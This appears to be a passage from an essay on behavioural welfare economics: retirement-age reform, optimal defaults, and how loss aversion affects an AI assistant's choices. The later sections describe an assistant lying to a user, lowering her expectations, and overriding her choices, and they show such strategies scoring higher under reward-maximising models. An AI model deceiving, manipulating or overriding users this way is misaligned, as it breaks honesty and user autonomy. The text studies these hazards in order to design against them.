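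### Retirement in Germany

Reck and Seibold apply their analysis to German workers born in 1946, whose normal retirement age was 65. Workers were about thirty times as likely to retire in the month they turned 65 as the rest of the distribution of retirement ages would suggest, although the pension rules gave them a financial reason not to retire exactly then. In the best-fitting model, retiring at 65 is a reference point for leisure. Workers behaved as if each month of work beyond it cost them an extra 46 percent of a month's gross wage.

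Raising the normal retirement age lowers the amount of leisure that workers regard as normal. A bigger pension bonus for each year of later retirement raises the price of leisure instead. Reck and Seibold simulated raising the normal age by one year without cutting benefits and, separately, raising the bonus from 6 to 10.4 percent a year. They chose 10.4 percent so that both reforms would delay retirement by 4.5 months on average.

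| Effect per worker | Normal age from 65 to 66 | Bonus from 6% to 10.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own welfare, bias reading | +€1,280 | +€9,960 |
| Workers' own welfare, reward reading | +€2,391 | +€1,217 |
| Total including pension finances, bias reading | +€7,638 | +€8,219 |
| Total including pension finances, reward reading | +€8,749 | −€523 |

The total for the higher normal age is positive whether loss aversion is read as a bias or as part of the reward, but the total for the bonus is positive on one reading and negative on the other. The best bonus is 20.4 percent a year on the bias reading and 7.8 percent on the reward reading.

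Germany links full benefits to the normal retirement age, so raising that age also cuts pensions for people who retire before it. With that cut included, the average worker loses €2,379 on the bias reading and €1,268 on the reward reading, and the total stays positive only because the pension system gains. An assistant working for one of these workers would therefore oppose the reform, though a government might reasonably support it.

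The agreement also weakens if workers have a reference point for income as well as leisure. Some people who retire at 65 might have stopped earlier but kept working to reach the income they regarded as normal. Reck and Seibold estimate that they make up 13 percent of those who cluster at 65, and at that share both totals remain positive. The total turns negative at 18 percent on the reward reading but stays positive up to about 40 percent on the bias reading, so between those shares the totals have opposite signs. Proposition 1 does not rule this out, because it covers only one person at a time, and a reform that helps some people and hurts others can have a different net effect on each reading.

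The 13 percent estimate depends on assumptions about when people would have retired without a reference point. The data provide little evidence about this because few Germans work past 65. In the published abstract, Reck and Seibold claim positive effects only for "local increases" in the normal retirement age.

### Choosing a default

An assistant also has to decide what happens if its user does nothing. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2022) studies this choice when nobody knows whether people's tendency to stick with a default is a preference or a mistake. Goldin and Reck conclude that, in a broad class of models, a planner can't find the best policy without at least partly resolving that question.

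In the 2020 version of Goldin and Reck's paper, people choose as if opting out of the default had a cost. A share π of that cost, anywhere from 0 to 1, is real. One possible source of the apparent cost is that people feel they already own the default option and don't want to give it up.

Suppose half of an assistant's users prefer a mug and half prefer chocolate, getting the preferred good is worth an extra 1, and people act as if opting out of a default lowered their welfare by 1.5. If the default is a mug, nobody opts out, and the half who prefer chocolate lose 1 each, for an average loss of 0.5. If the assistant makes everyone choose, they all get what they prefer, but each loses 1.5π, where π is the fraction of the 1.5 that is a real loss. Making them choose is therefore better if π is below one third and worse if it is above. Goldin and Reck prove more generally that forcing a choice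 is at least as good as any default when π is low enough for everyone, and is the worst policy available when π is high enough.

They also looked at retirement savings at one American firm. If less than 8 percent of the apparent cost of opting out was real (about $160 for the median employee), the best policy was to make employees choose a savings rate. Above that threshold, the best policy was to set the default that the fewest employees would reject, which at this firm was the rate that earned the largest employer contribution. These figures assume that employees who choose for themselves choose well. If they save too little, making them choose is less attractive.

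The dilemma disappears when everyone wants the same thing, because the planner can make that the default. An assistant with a single user is often close to this position. If it knows she would pick the chocolate when she owned neither good, it can give her the chocolate at the start, and nobody has to decide later whether to take away a mug.

### An incentive to lower expectations

Under simple loss aversion, falling short of the reference point hurts, but exceeding it brings no bonus. Lowering the reference point then never reduces measured welfare, whether loss aversion is treated as reward or as bias. Reck and Seibold acknowledge that their baseline results, taken at face value, would imply that a government should raise the normal retirement age as far as it can. If people also enjoy gains, and loss aversion is treated as reward, the incentive to lower the reference point has no limit,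 because every further drop in expectations makes the same outcome feel like a bigger gain.

A program that can influence what people expect would have the same incentive. In the swap example, suppose the assistant falsely tells its user that her item was only on loan. If she believes this and stops regarding the item as hers, both items become gains, scoring 2 for the old one and 2.4 for the new one, so she takes the new one. Her welfare rises from 1 to 1.2 on the bias reading and from 1 to 2.4 on the reward reading. Because the lie raises her welfare on both readings, uncertainty about π doesn't protect her from it.

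One objection is that the calculation leaves out how she feels when she hears that the item isn't hers. If this counts as a loss of 2, her total on the reward reading falls to 0.4, and lying is no longer better than telling the truth. But the assistant could avoid that loss by keeping her expectations low from the start. It could routinely tell her that her parcels will be late and her applications will fail, so that every ordinary outcome would seem like a success.

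Reck and Seibold offer three reasons why governments may not set extreme reference points. Workers wouldn't believe that 80 is a normal age to retire, raising the age is unpopular because it usually comes with benefit cuts, and lowering the reference point for one good can raise it for another, as with leisure and income. None of these does much to protect an assistant's user, who may be unable to check what it tells her.

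A designer could instead measure gains and losses from the expectations the user would have had without the assistant's influence. This removes the reward for making users pessimistic, but it goes too far if it also removes the reward for giving them useful bad news. Someone whose train is late is better off knowing, partly because she can then expect to arrive late. The designer would have to distinguish informing people from managing their expectations, and to count being informed as something people want even when the news hurts.

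### An incentive to override people

The bias reading creates another hazard, because a program that models someone's choices as mistakes can have better expected results by taking control of them. In another appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a program that can leave a person alone or override her, which means changing her behaviour so that she pursues whatever goal the program selects. The methods they have in mind range from manipulative advertising to drugs and brain surgery.

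If the person isn't fully rational, leaving her alone yields less of her true reward than overriding her so that she pursues it perfectly. A program that only maximizes her reward will therefore override her. Other researchers had argued that a robot shouldn't blindly obey an irrational human, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "the darker side of that argument".

The swap example shows how little irrationality this takes. With β = 2.2, about 21 percent of users would accept the swap if the assistant offered it. On the bias reading, the 79 percent who refuse each give up 0.2, so swapping without asking would gain an average of 0.16 per user. On the reward reading, the 21 percent who accept each lose 0.6, so never offering the swap would avoid an average loss of 0.13. A program that assumes Boltzmann choice treats users' inconsistency as error, so on either reading it can do better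 by deciding for them. If it weighs both readings, deciding for users has a higher expected value than asking them at every value of *q* except 0.25.

Even a perfectly rational person isn't safe. Suppose the program thinks there is a small chance ε that whatever goal it instils in her would become what she really wants. Left alone, she earns 50. If the program makes her crave something it can easily supply, she earns 100 by the standard of the new goal and 49.6 by the standard of the old one. With ε = 0.01, overriding her is worth

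$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 49.6 \approx 50.1$$

which is slightly more than leaving her alone. The program can search through every possible craving for one that makes this sum larger.

Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her behaviour earns much less of her true reward than it could. This definition would cover a craving that left her far worse off by her original standard, but not the one in the example, which loses her less than 1 percent of what she could have earned. It also permits a program to turn someone into a perfect pursuer of her own goals, and even counts failing to do so as overriding. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. A designer who cares about those would have to add them to the person's reward or limit what the program may do. A limit is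 easier to state. For example, the assistant may suggest a swap but never make one without consent. This would sometimes leave people with worse mugs, but that seems a small loss when the program can't tell whether it is correcting a mistake. The limit also wouldn't rule out the lie that the item was on loan, because the user consents to that swap.

### What asking can settle

The assistant can settle some factual questions by asking the user for her reasons. She may say that the item was a present from her sister, that she had always meant to replace it, or that she doesn't yet think of it as hers. The first answer would suggest that the item is worth more to her than the value of 1 the assistant had assumed, and the last would change the assistant's estimate of her reference point.

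The assistant could also ask whether she wants help in overcoming her reluctance to part with things. A designer who believes that people should have the final say on this can simply follow her answer. For a designer who regards the answer as evidence about some further fact, its value depends on how reliable it is. Suppose the assistant starts with *q* = 0.5. Without asking, it would keep the item. A perfectly reliable answer would let it swap in the half of cases where the bias reading is right, for an average gain of 0.1. If the answer is right only 80 percent of the time, the average gain falls to

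$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.02$$

which is hardly worth interrupting her for. The gain is small because a wrong answer in favour of swapping costs three times as much as a right one brings.

A person's verdict on her own rationality may not be very reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that question order can affect how people assess their own values, and that people partly overlook their own biases. They conclude that the verdict depends on her history and on how the issue is presented to her. An assistant that writes the question therefore influences the answer. It has a reason to ask about "clutter" if it gets more reward when users agree to swaps, or about "treasured possessions" if it gets more when they refuse.

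A designer can reduce this pressure by fixing the wording in advance and giving the assistant the same reward whatever the user says. But the figure of 80 percent was only an assumption, and experiments can't supply a better one. To measure how often people are right about whether their loss aversion is a bias, a researcher would need people for whom the correct answer was already known.
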